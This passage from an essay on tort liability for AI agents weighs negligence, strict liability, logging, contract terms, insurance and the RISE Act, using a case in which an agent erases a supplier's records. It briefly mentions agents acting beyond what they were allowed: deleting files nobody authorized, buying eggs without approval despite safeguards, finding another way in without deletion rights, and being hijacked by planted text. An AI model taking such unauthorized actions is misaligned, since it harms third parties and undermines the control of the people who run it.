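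A similar defence can apply to the victim. Suppose a $500 backup would halve the supplier's loss and, if everyone else is careful, save the supplier's side $1,000 a year on average. The backup is worth buying, but a supplier that always gets full compensation has no reason to buy it. Reducing compensation for suppliers without backups gives them a reason.

Herbosch recommends a similar combination after considering how liability affects developers, deployers and victims. In one example, a doctor relies on an AI system that misreads a patient's scan. The patient may not know that the doctor used AI and cannot prevent the mistake, so making the patient bear the loss would serve no purpose. Herbosch would let such victims claim against both the developer and the deployer.

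Herbosch proposes strict liability for the developer, reduced when the deployer was careless. The deployer would pay only if relying on the system was unreasonable given what the deployer knew. The more the developer disclosed, the stricter this standard would be for the deployer, which gives the developer a reason to explain the system's limits. Herbosch also thinks developers should not be exempt from liability just because their system outperforms humans, since they should keep improving it.

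Herbosch's test for deployers is useful when logs are missing, because a court can often learn what the developer told the deployer from manuals, contracts and emails written before the accident. These may show that the deployer ignored a clear warning about letting the agent delete files, though they won't show why the agent deleted a particular file. Herbosch doesn't distinguish users from deployers, but by the same reasoning, someone who types one routine request and knows little about how the agent works should owe much less care than the business that configured it.

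Sometimes the victim is the business that chose the agent, as PocketOS was. Herbosch considers strict liability the best rule for highly complex systems even in these cases. Herbosch argues that competition could give developers enough reason to improve their products if customers were fully informed, because they would choose the safer ones. But customers can't be fully informed, because even the developer can't fully predict what a complex agent will do.

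### How many agents people run

Even if all three parties take care, the agent still causes an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Under negligence the supplier bears that loss, because nobody was careless. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates the consequences with taxis. Under negligence, drivers who take proper care don't pay for the pedestrians they still occasionally hit. Competition then keeps fares too low to reflect those injuries, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the injuries and people take fewer rides.

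Shavell distinguishes the activity level, which is how many times someone does a risky thing, from the care taken each time. If doing it z times has a total benefit b(z), society should maximize b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), where x is the cost of care each time and p(x)h is the expected harm that remains. A careful injurer under negligence maximizes b(z) − zx instead, because it doesn't pay for that harm.

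Suppose an agent is worth $10,000 a year to its developer, deployer and user together, before the cost of precautions. Precautions cost $9,000, so under negligence the three gain $1,000 and run the agent. The supplier loses an average of $2,000 a year, so society is $1,000 worse off. Under strict liability with a fault defence, the developer would also have to pay that $2,000, and the agent would no longer be worth running. Under negligence, 10,000 such agents would cause about 20 deletions a year, costing suppliers $20 million while the people running the agents gained $10 million.

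Strict liability for the developer alone can reduce the use of agents too much. Because the deployer and user stop taking care, each agent costs $15,000 a year instead of $11,000. An agent worth $12,000 would then be too expensive to run, although it would produce a net benefit of $1,000 if everyone took care.

Weil uses the activity-level argument to support strict liability for frontier AI. Weil says negligence depends on whether the developer took enough precautions, so a developer isn't negligent if no known precaution would have prevented the harmful act. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Courts have said, for example, that a drug company can breach its duty by selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous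 behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan's answer works for a decision to release one dangerous model, which a jury can examine, but less well for thousands of ordinary decisions to use a purchasing agent for one more task. Each may seem reasonable, and a jury is unlikely to find a company careless for running 10,000 agents when 8,000 would have been better. Strict liability affects those decisions without a court having to judge any of them.

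The case for negligence is stronger when agents benefit people who don't pay for them. If the $10,000 agent also produced safety knowledge worth $3,000 to other businesses, society would gain $2,000 by running it. Strict liability would stop that use, while negligence would allow it. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main arguments against general strict liability for AI developers. Herbosch accepts that outside benefits can justify lower liability, but notes that victims would then bear part of the loss, and suggests insurance schemes or government subsidies instead. The argument seems weaker for purchasing agents than for AI used in drug research, because most of the benefit of faster ordering goes to the businesses that pay for it.

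Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both sides' activity levels exactly right. Injurers and victims would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right level. A supplier that always receives compensation may let too many customers' agents into its system. One that bears the remaining losses may let in fewer, but then the companies running the agents don't count those losses. Strict liability is the better choice if limiting risky uses of agents matters more than making suppliers more selective about access.

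### Defendants with too little to lose

Weil's argument for punitive damages concerns disasters that no developer could pay for, but a small company may have too little to lose even in an ordinary case. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied this with a model of injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a strictly liable developer has $300,000. Its precaution reduces the yearly chance of losing that money by one percentage point, so it saves the developer $3,000 and costs $5,000. The developer takes care only if it has at least $500,000 to lose. (Counting the money it has already spent on care lowers the figure slightly, to $495,000.)

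The threshold is also $500,000 for a deployer or user that is strictly liable for the whole loss, because each of their precautions prevents twice as much harm as it costs. Few individuals have that much. For a user with $50,000, a precaution that costs $1,000 would save them only $100. Making such users liable could ruin some of them without making the others more careful, so it would be better for the deployer to build the check into the agent.

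In theory, negligence can give defendants with limited assets more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful company escapes liability. If the other parties are careful and the supplier can always prove carelessness, a developer needs only about $417,000 in assets to have enough reason to take care under negligence. A developer with $450,000 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

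That advantage disappears quickly when evidence is missing. If the supplier can prove the developer's carelessness only half the time, the developer needs about $833,000. Negligence does better than strict liability in this example only if the chance of proof is above 83%, which is unlikely when nobody can say who authorized the act.

Ramakrishnan thinks the insolvency problem is an important reason to prefer negligence for very large harms. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might choose the safer release, because that improves its chances of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

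In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on safety to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options.

That seems right about the $50 million option but not about the $200 million one. If the developer spends only $10 million and is sure to lose in court after a disaster, it has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. Its expected payment is $50 million, or $60 million including the safety program. It would therefore spend $50 million if that were enough to avoid liability, but not $200 million, even though the most expensive option is by far the best for society.

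Shavell suggests that the government could tax parties who couldn't pay damages on the harm they are expected to cause. A tax of $20,000 a year without the precaution and $10,000 with it would lead the developer in the erased-records case to take care, and even a small company could probably afford it. But the government would need to know the risk, which nobody has measured for AI agents. Shavell also suggests regulation and criminal penalties, which could work where the threat of damages doesn't.

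Vicarious liability could make a wealthier company pay when another company can't, which would give the wealthier one a reason to supervise the other. This only helps if the wealthier company has some control over the risk, as a developer may when it runs a small deployer's agent on its own servers.

### What happened in other industries

Data on other industries suggest that companies respond to liability, but not always by taking more care. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) considers companies that contract out risky work to small firms with hardly any assets. This can protect the larger company from liability, but the small firms may take too little care and cause accidents that the larger company still has to pay for. The study applies this idea to the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill increased their liability.

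A large business could likewise have a poorly funded company run its AI agents, so that suppliers harmed by the agents could sue only a company unable to pay damages. The oil industry's experience suggests that higher liability doesn't necessarily make this tactic more common. But an oil company that hires a poorly funded contractor may still have to pay for the cleanup, so the comparison is useful only if the law can also hold the business behind the AI deployer liable.

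Liability can also make suppliers or their customers abandon useful products. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden increase in liability risk for US suppliers of polymers for medical implants. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Innovation in implants fell substantially, although the polymer suppliers' own patenting didn't change significantly.

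An AI developer that was strictly liable for everything its customers do could forbid them to use its model for purchasing agents if those agents brought it little revenue but many lawsuits. The companies that build the agents would lose more from such a ban than the developer would.

However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses, change the model or cut off a careless customer. A polymer supplier can't do anything similar once a surgeon has put an implant in a patient. Liability should therefore lead such developers to make more safety improvements and fewer complete withdrawals. The implant study is probably a better guide to how developers of openly released models will respond, because they have much less control after release.

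Galasso and Luo also combined data on lawsuits and new products from leading medical device companies. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), they report that companies became less likely to introduce new products in the types of device that had attracted lawsuits, whether or not they had been sued themselves. The decline didn't spread to other types of device, and the companies' patenting didn't slow down.

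If AI companies reacted the same way, many lawsuits over purchasing agents might delay new purchasing agents without affecting coding assistants or slowing research on the underlying models. But the effects could spread more easily in AI, because the same model often powers both products. The medical device study measures product launches, not injuries, so fewer launches could mean that patients lost useful devices or that companies held back dangerous ones.

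Road accidents account for about half of all tort litigation in the United States, according to Shavell's 2005 survey, but the threat of a lawsuit may have little effect on how people drive, because they already fear injury and criminal charges. An agent that erases a supplier's records doesn't physically endanger the people running it, so liability could affect how carefully companies use AI agents more than it affects how people drive, if those companies expect victims to find them and win in court.

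The effect of liability rules on AI companies will be hard to measure. Researchers often compare states that change a liability rule with states that don't, but a developer usually sells the same model in all of them. If a developer makes its model safer because of California's rules, customers in Texas get the safer model too, so comparing the two states could wrongly suggest that the rules had no effect.

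## Effects on record-keeping, contracts and insurance

A company can lower its expected payments without preventing any accidents by making it harder to prove what its agent did. It can also use a contract to pass the loss to another company, or pay an insurer to cover it. The default liability rule affects how much a company gains from each of these.

### What a log is worth under each rule

If the supplier in the erased-records case can win only by proving that somebody authorized the deletion, the deployer has good reason from the outset not to keep a full log of its agent's instructions, permissions and commands. A log might show that one of the deployer's managers gave the order. Without a log, the probability that a manager gave it stays at 30%, and the claim against the deployer fails.

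In a negligence case, a log can help either side. It might show that the deployer gave the agent deletion rights it didn't need, or that it withheld those rights and the agent found another way in. It might also show that the victim was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that in four states and the District of Columbia, victims who are even 1% at fault recover nothing. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* reporter, logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account, and it spent $31.43 on eggs without his approval. In Maryland, one of the four states, a record of that login might be enough to defeat a negligence claim.

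Careful deployers therefore have more reason to keep logs than careless ones do. If companies act accordingly, a missing log becomes evidence of carelessness.

Under strict liability, a careless deployer gains much less by hiding its carelessness, because it has to pay the supplier anyway. But it can still avoid paying if nobody can trace the deletion to its agent.

| Rule | What a company can gain from missing evidence | What it can gain from a good log |
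|---|---|---|
| The victim must prove authorization | It escapes if its own staff gave the order | Little, unless it wants to blame the user |
| Negligence | It escapes if it was careless | Proof that it was careful |
| Presumption of carelessness | Little, because it loses if it can't explain itself | Proof that it was careful |
| Vicarious liability | The victim may be unable to link the act to the agent's work | Proof that the act was a frolic |
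| Strict liability | It escapes if nobody can trace the harm to its agent | Proof it can use to recover money from a careless deployer or user |

### Tests that create evidence against the developer

If a developer's tests show that its model can behave destructively, and an agent using that model later erases a supplier's records, the supplier can use the results to argue that the model was capable of it and that the developer knew. As Ramakrishnan points out, proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. The tests may help the developer show that it took care, but a self-interested company could decide that it is legally safer not to test. Ramakrishnan expects this problem to be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators in those industries can require tests and disclosure.

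Strict liability would make the developer pay whether or not it knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at most, because evidence of serious wrongdoing would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but the remaining damages might be too low to make companies careful.

Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer. In a negligence case, a careful developer can admit its model caused the harm and still win. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its new model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its records may show that an attacker used it. If people can run the model on their own computers, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used.

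Suppose the model would cause $4 million of harm a year if the developer hosted it and $10 million if anyone could download it. Victims could trace 90% of the harm to a hosted model but only 20% to a downloaded one. A strictly liable developer would pay $3.6 million a year if it hosted the model and $2 million if it released it, so liability would favor the more harmful choice. Under negligence, it would pay nothing for careful hosting and up to $2 million if courts considered the release careless. (The fees it earns from hosting could easily matter more than any of these figures.)

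Negligence rules also give developers a reason to hide evidence, because proof of carelessness can help a victim prove causation too. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that a court may infer causation when a careless act raises the risk of a certain accident and that accident then happens. A developer that hides its carelessness can therefore make both carelessness and causation harder to prove. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can remove these incentives, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate the risks of their models.

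### When keeping the log is cheaper

An adverse inference can make keeping a log cheaper than not keeping one. Suppose again that the developer and user are careful, and that a careless deployer has to pay the supplier's full loss. Permissions that exclude deletion cost the deployer $3,000 a year and cut the expected loss from $8,000 to $2,000.

An agent's logs cost little to store. An agent that logs 50 megabytes a day produces about 110 gigabytes in six years. Storing that much costs about $30 a year at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. Suppose securing and searching the logs costs another $370 a year in staff time.

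The log may also contain customers' names, private emails and confidential prices. If there is a 0.2% chance each year of a leak that costs $200,000, this adds another $400, for a total of $800. European data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it.

The table is based on the assumption that a log always shows whether the deployer was careful. If there is no log and no adverse inference, the supplier wins 20% of the time against a careless deployer and never against a careful one. With the inference, a deployer without a log loses 80% of the time, careful or not.

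| Deployer's choice | Yearly cost without the inference | Yearly cost with the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, keeps a log | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| Careful, no log | $3,000 | $4,600 |
| Careless, keeps a log | $8,800 | $8,800 |
| Careless, no log | $1,600 | $6,400 |

The inference changes the deployer's cheapest choice from being careless and keeping no log to being careful and keeping one. It has this effect even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time, as long as it succeeds at least 48% of the time. If the log cost more than $1,600 a year, the deployer would still take care but would stop keeping the log.

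A court can't easily draw this inference if the deployer never had a duty to keep a log. The six-year record-keeping duty in the Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill covers only frontier developers, so it wouldn't require the deployer in the erased-records case to keep the missing log.

### How contracts move the loss

Whoever has to pay the supplier may be able to pass the loss to someone else under a contract. Companies use three main kinds of clause. A disclaimer denies any promise that the product will work properly, a cap limits what one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity requires one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

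Large developers' terms generally make customers responsible for what agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers "responsible for actions" that agents take. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from that October, make users responsible for "all Actions". The December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms made users "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything the agents did.

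The liability caps for individuals are low. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to six months of the user's fees or $100, whichever is more. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) use twelve months of fees or $100. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, even if an agent emptied their bank account, unless local law overrides the cap. Anthropic's consumer terms also require individuals to cover claims against the company that arise from their use of the service, while OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses.

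Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to deployers, limit ordinary damages to the past twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits and lost data. Anthropic promises to cover certain intellectual property claims against its customers, but makes no such promise about files that an agent destroys. Customers must cover outsiders' claims related to inputs from the customer or its users, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The cap doesn't apply to these indemnities.

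Suppose the deployer in the erased-records case accepted similar terms and paid the developer $60,000 last year. If the supplier collects $1,000,000 from the deployer, the deployer can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, and perhaps nothing, because the terms exclude lost data. If the supplier collects from the developer instead, the developer can demand the full $1,000,000 from the deployer under the indemnity, arguing that the claim relates to the user's instruction, which is an input. The deployer's best answer is that the indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own violations of law, such as supplying a defective product.

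Contracts can also affect what evidence is available. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's inputs and outputs if the customer asks, unless the law requires it to keep them, though copies may remain in backups. A deployer that keeps no log could therefore have the developer's copy destroyed too, before anyone foresees a lawsuit. The terms also send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a later victim may never learn what an earlier case revealed about the same agent.

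### What contracts can't take from the victim

The supplier never accepted the developer's terms, so the caps and disclaimers in them don't limit its claim. The supplier's own sales contract with the deployer might limit what it can recover from the deployer. The developer's terms can also hurt the supplier indirectly if only the deployer is liable and has few assets, because a cap can prevent the deployer from getting money from the developer to pay the supplier.

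Some contract clauses give companies better reasons to take care. In the erased-records case, when the developer is strictly liable and nobody else pays, the total cost of precautions and expected losses is $15,000 a year. An indemnity that always makes the deployer reimburse the developer raises the total to $17,000, because the developer then has no reason to spend $5,000 on safety. If the deployer has to reimburse the developer only when the deployer gives the agent deletion rights, both companies take care and the total falls to $12,000.

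The Future of Life Institute's model bills would void both indemnities, partly because deployers have limited ability to test the models. That limit is a strong objection to an indemnity that always makes the deployer pay, but a weak one to an indemnity that depends on permissions the deployer controls. Under the product liability bill, a developer could still ask a court to make a careless deployer pay part of the damages, but would have to prove what the deployer contributed to the harm. The narrower indemnity could settle the deployer's responsibility in advance by specifying which permissions make it pay.

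The same bill would void terms that waive or limit claims under it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the AI LEAD Act would stop developers from using user agreements to waive rights or restrict where people can sue. Voiding these terms would mainly help victims who accepted them, such as a business whose own agent erases its files.

### What insurance covers when nobody gave the order

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so insurers need to know which default rule applies. *Untangling AI Liability*, by Abraham and Sharkey, considers how the availability of insurance should influence what AI liability it is reasonable to impose.

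General liability policies cover accidental injuries and property damage, but usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. In the erased-records case, the deployer's insurer would struggle to rely on that exclusion without proof that the deployer ordered the deletion. But the policy probably wouldn't pay for the records anyway, because the standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property and excludes liability for its loss.

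Cyber insurance is more likely to cover the loss. It typically covers the policyholder's own costs after a security breach and claims from others harmed by the breach. Many policies pay only if the loss involved unauthorized access or malicious software. An attack that used planted text to take over the agent might meet that condition, but an agent's misuse of a valid login might not. The supplier's cyber policy might pay to rebuild the records. Its insurer could then sue the deployer in the supplier's place, but it would also be unable to show that anyone authorized the act.

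Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses when a technology product or service fails. It suits a developer, or a deployer that sells access to agents, better than a company that uses an agent only for its own purchases.

Insurers started adding explicit AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These apply to generative AI, meaning systems that create content such as text or code, and so probably to a purchasing agent that runs on a language model. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

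These exclusions could discourage good record-keeping. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and a log showing that an agent rather than an employee deleted the files would help it do so.

### Compulsory cover

Many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, and legislatures could require it of companies that run AI agents. This could help when a company has too few assets for liability alone to make it take precautions. For example, a strictly liable deployer with only $300,000 in assets won't spend $3,000 a year to remove its agent's deletion rights, because that reduces its own expected payments by only $1,800.

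An insurer selling the deployer a compulsory $1,000,000 policy could charge about $20,000 a year if the agent had deletion rights and $14,000 if it didn't, plus the insurer's own costs. The deployer would then save $6,000 in premiums by spending $3,000, and the policy would pay the supplier in full. This works only if the insurer can check the agent's permissions. If it charges every deployer the same premium, the deployer has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because taking care saves it nothing.

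Insurers also need to know how often agents cause harm. Haykel raises this problem for no-fault funds, which pay victims regardless of blame, but it also applies to compulsory insurance. If a legislature required insurance that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban agents run by companies that needed it. Haykel suggests a federal incident-reporting program, which would give insurers better data. Compulsory insurance would still not cover the largest disasters, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, no individual deployer could insure against.

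### Immunity in return for disclosure

Some proposals would instead encourage openness by reducing liability. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would protect developers from civil claims over errors that AI products make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. Errors can include actions as well as advice, so the bill could cover an accountant's AI agent.

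To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a description of the product's training data, testing and limitations, publish the instructions that shape its behavior, and warn professionals about known ways it can fail. If the developer didn't update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, it would lose immunity for later harm caused by the delay. The immunity also wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

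Senator Cynthia Lummis said when she introduced the RISE Act that it "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would still have to check what the systems produce (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). AIP's page on the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill was introduced in June 2025.

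The RISE Act would apply to the erased-records case only if the user was a licensed professional serving a client. If an accountant's agent erased the supplier's records, its immunity for developers seems broad enough to block the supplier's claim against the developer, even though the supplier was neither the accountant's client nor the developer's customer. The supplier would have to sue the accountant instead. The developer's disclosures would describe the product in general, so they wouldn't replace a missing log of what one agent did.

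The bill might make developers more willing to publish test results, because victims could use them in fewer lawsuits. However, a developer has to report a new failure only after discovering it, so a developer that stopped looking for failures could keep its immunity unless a court considered this reckless.

Haykel also discusses SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would let private organizations audit and certify developers, who would then have a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Haykel fears that these organizations would compete for business by being lenient, and that the state attorney general might not know enough to notice. An audit could also become outdated within weeks. Operator bought the eggs despite safeguards designed to prevent unapproved purchases, so even an expert developer can wrongly believe that its safeguards work.

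Haykel suggests three narrower protections. A law could limit immunity to certain uses, as the RISE Act does, or it could cap the damages a certified developer owes. It could also block claims only from customers who had chosen the product, so that outsiders could still sue. The last option would suit the supplier best. Customers can at least compare products and prices before they give up a claim, but the supplier had no say in which agent the deployer used.

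No-fault funds avoid the issue of immunity, but Haykel warns that if joining one is voluntary, developers of the safest systems may stay out to avoid subsidizing riskier competitors. Companies in the fund may also spend less on safety if the fund pays for the harm they cause. Haykel describes the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as one possible model. It pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the supplier quickly, but it would still need evidence of who was responsible for the deletion to get its money back.
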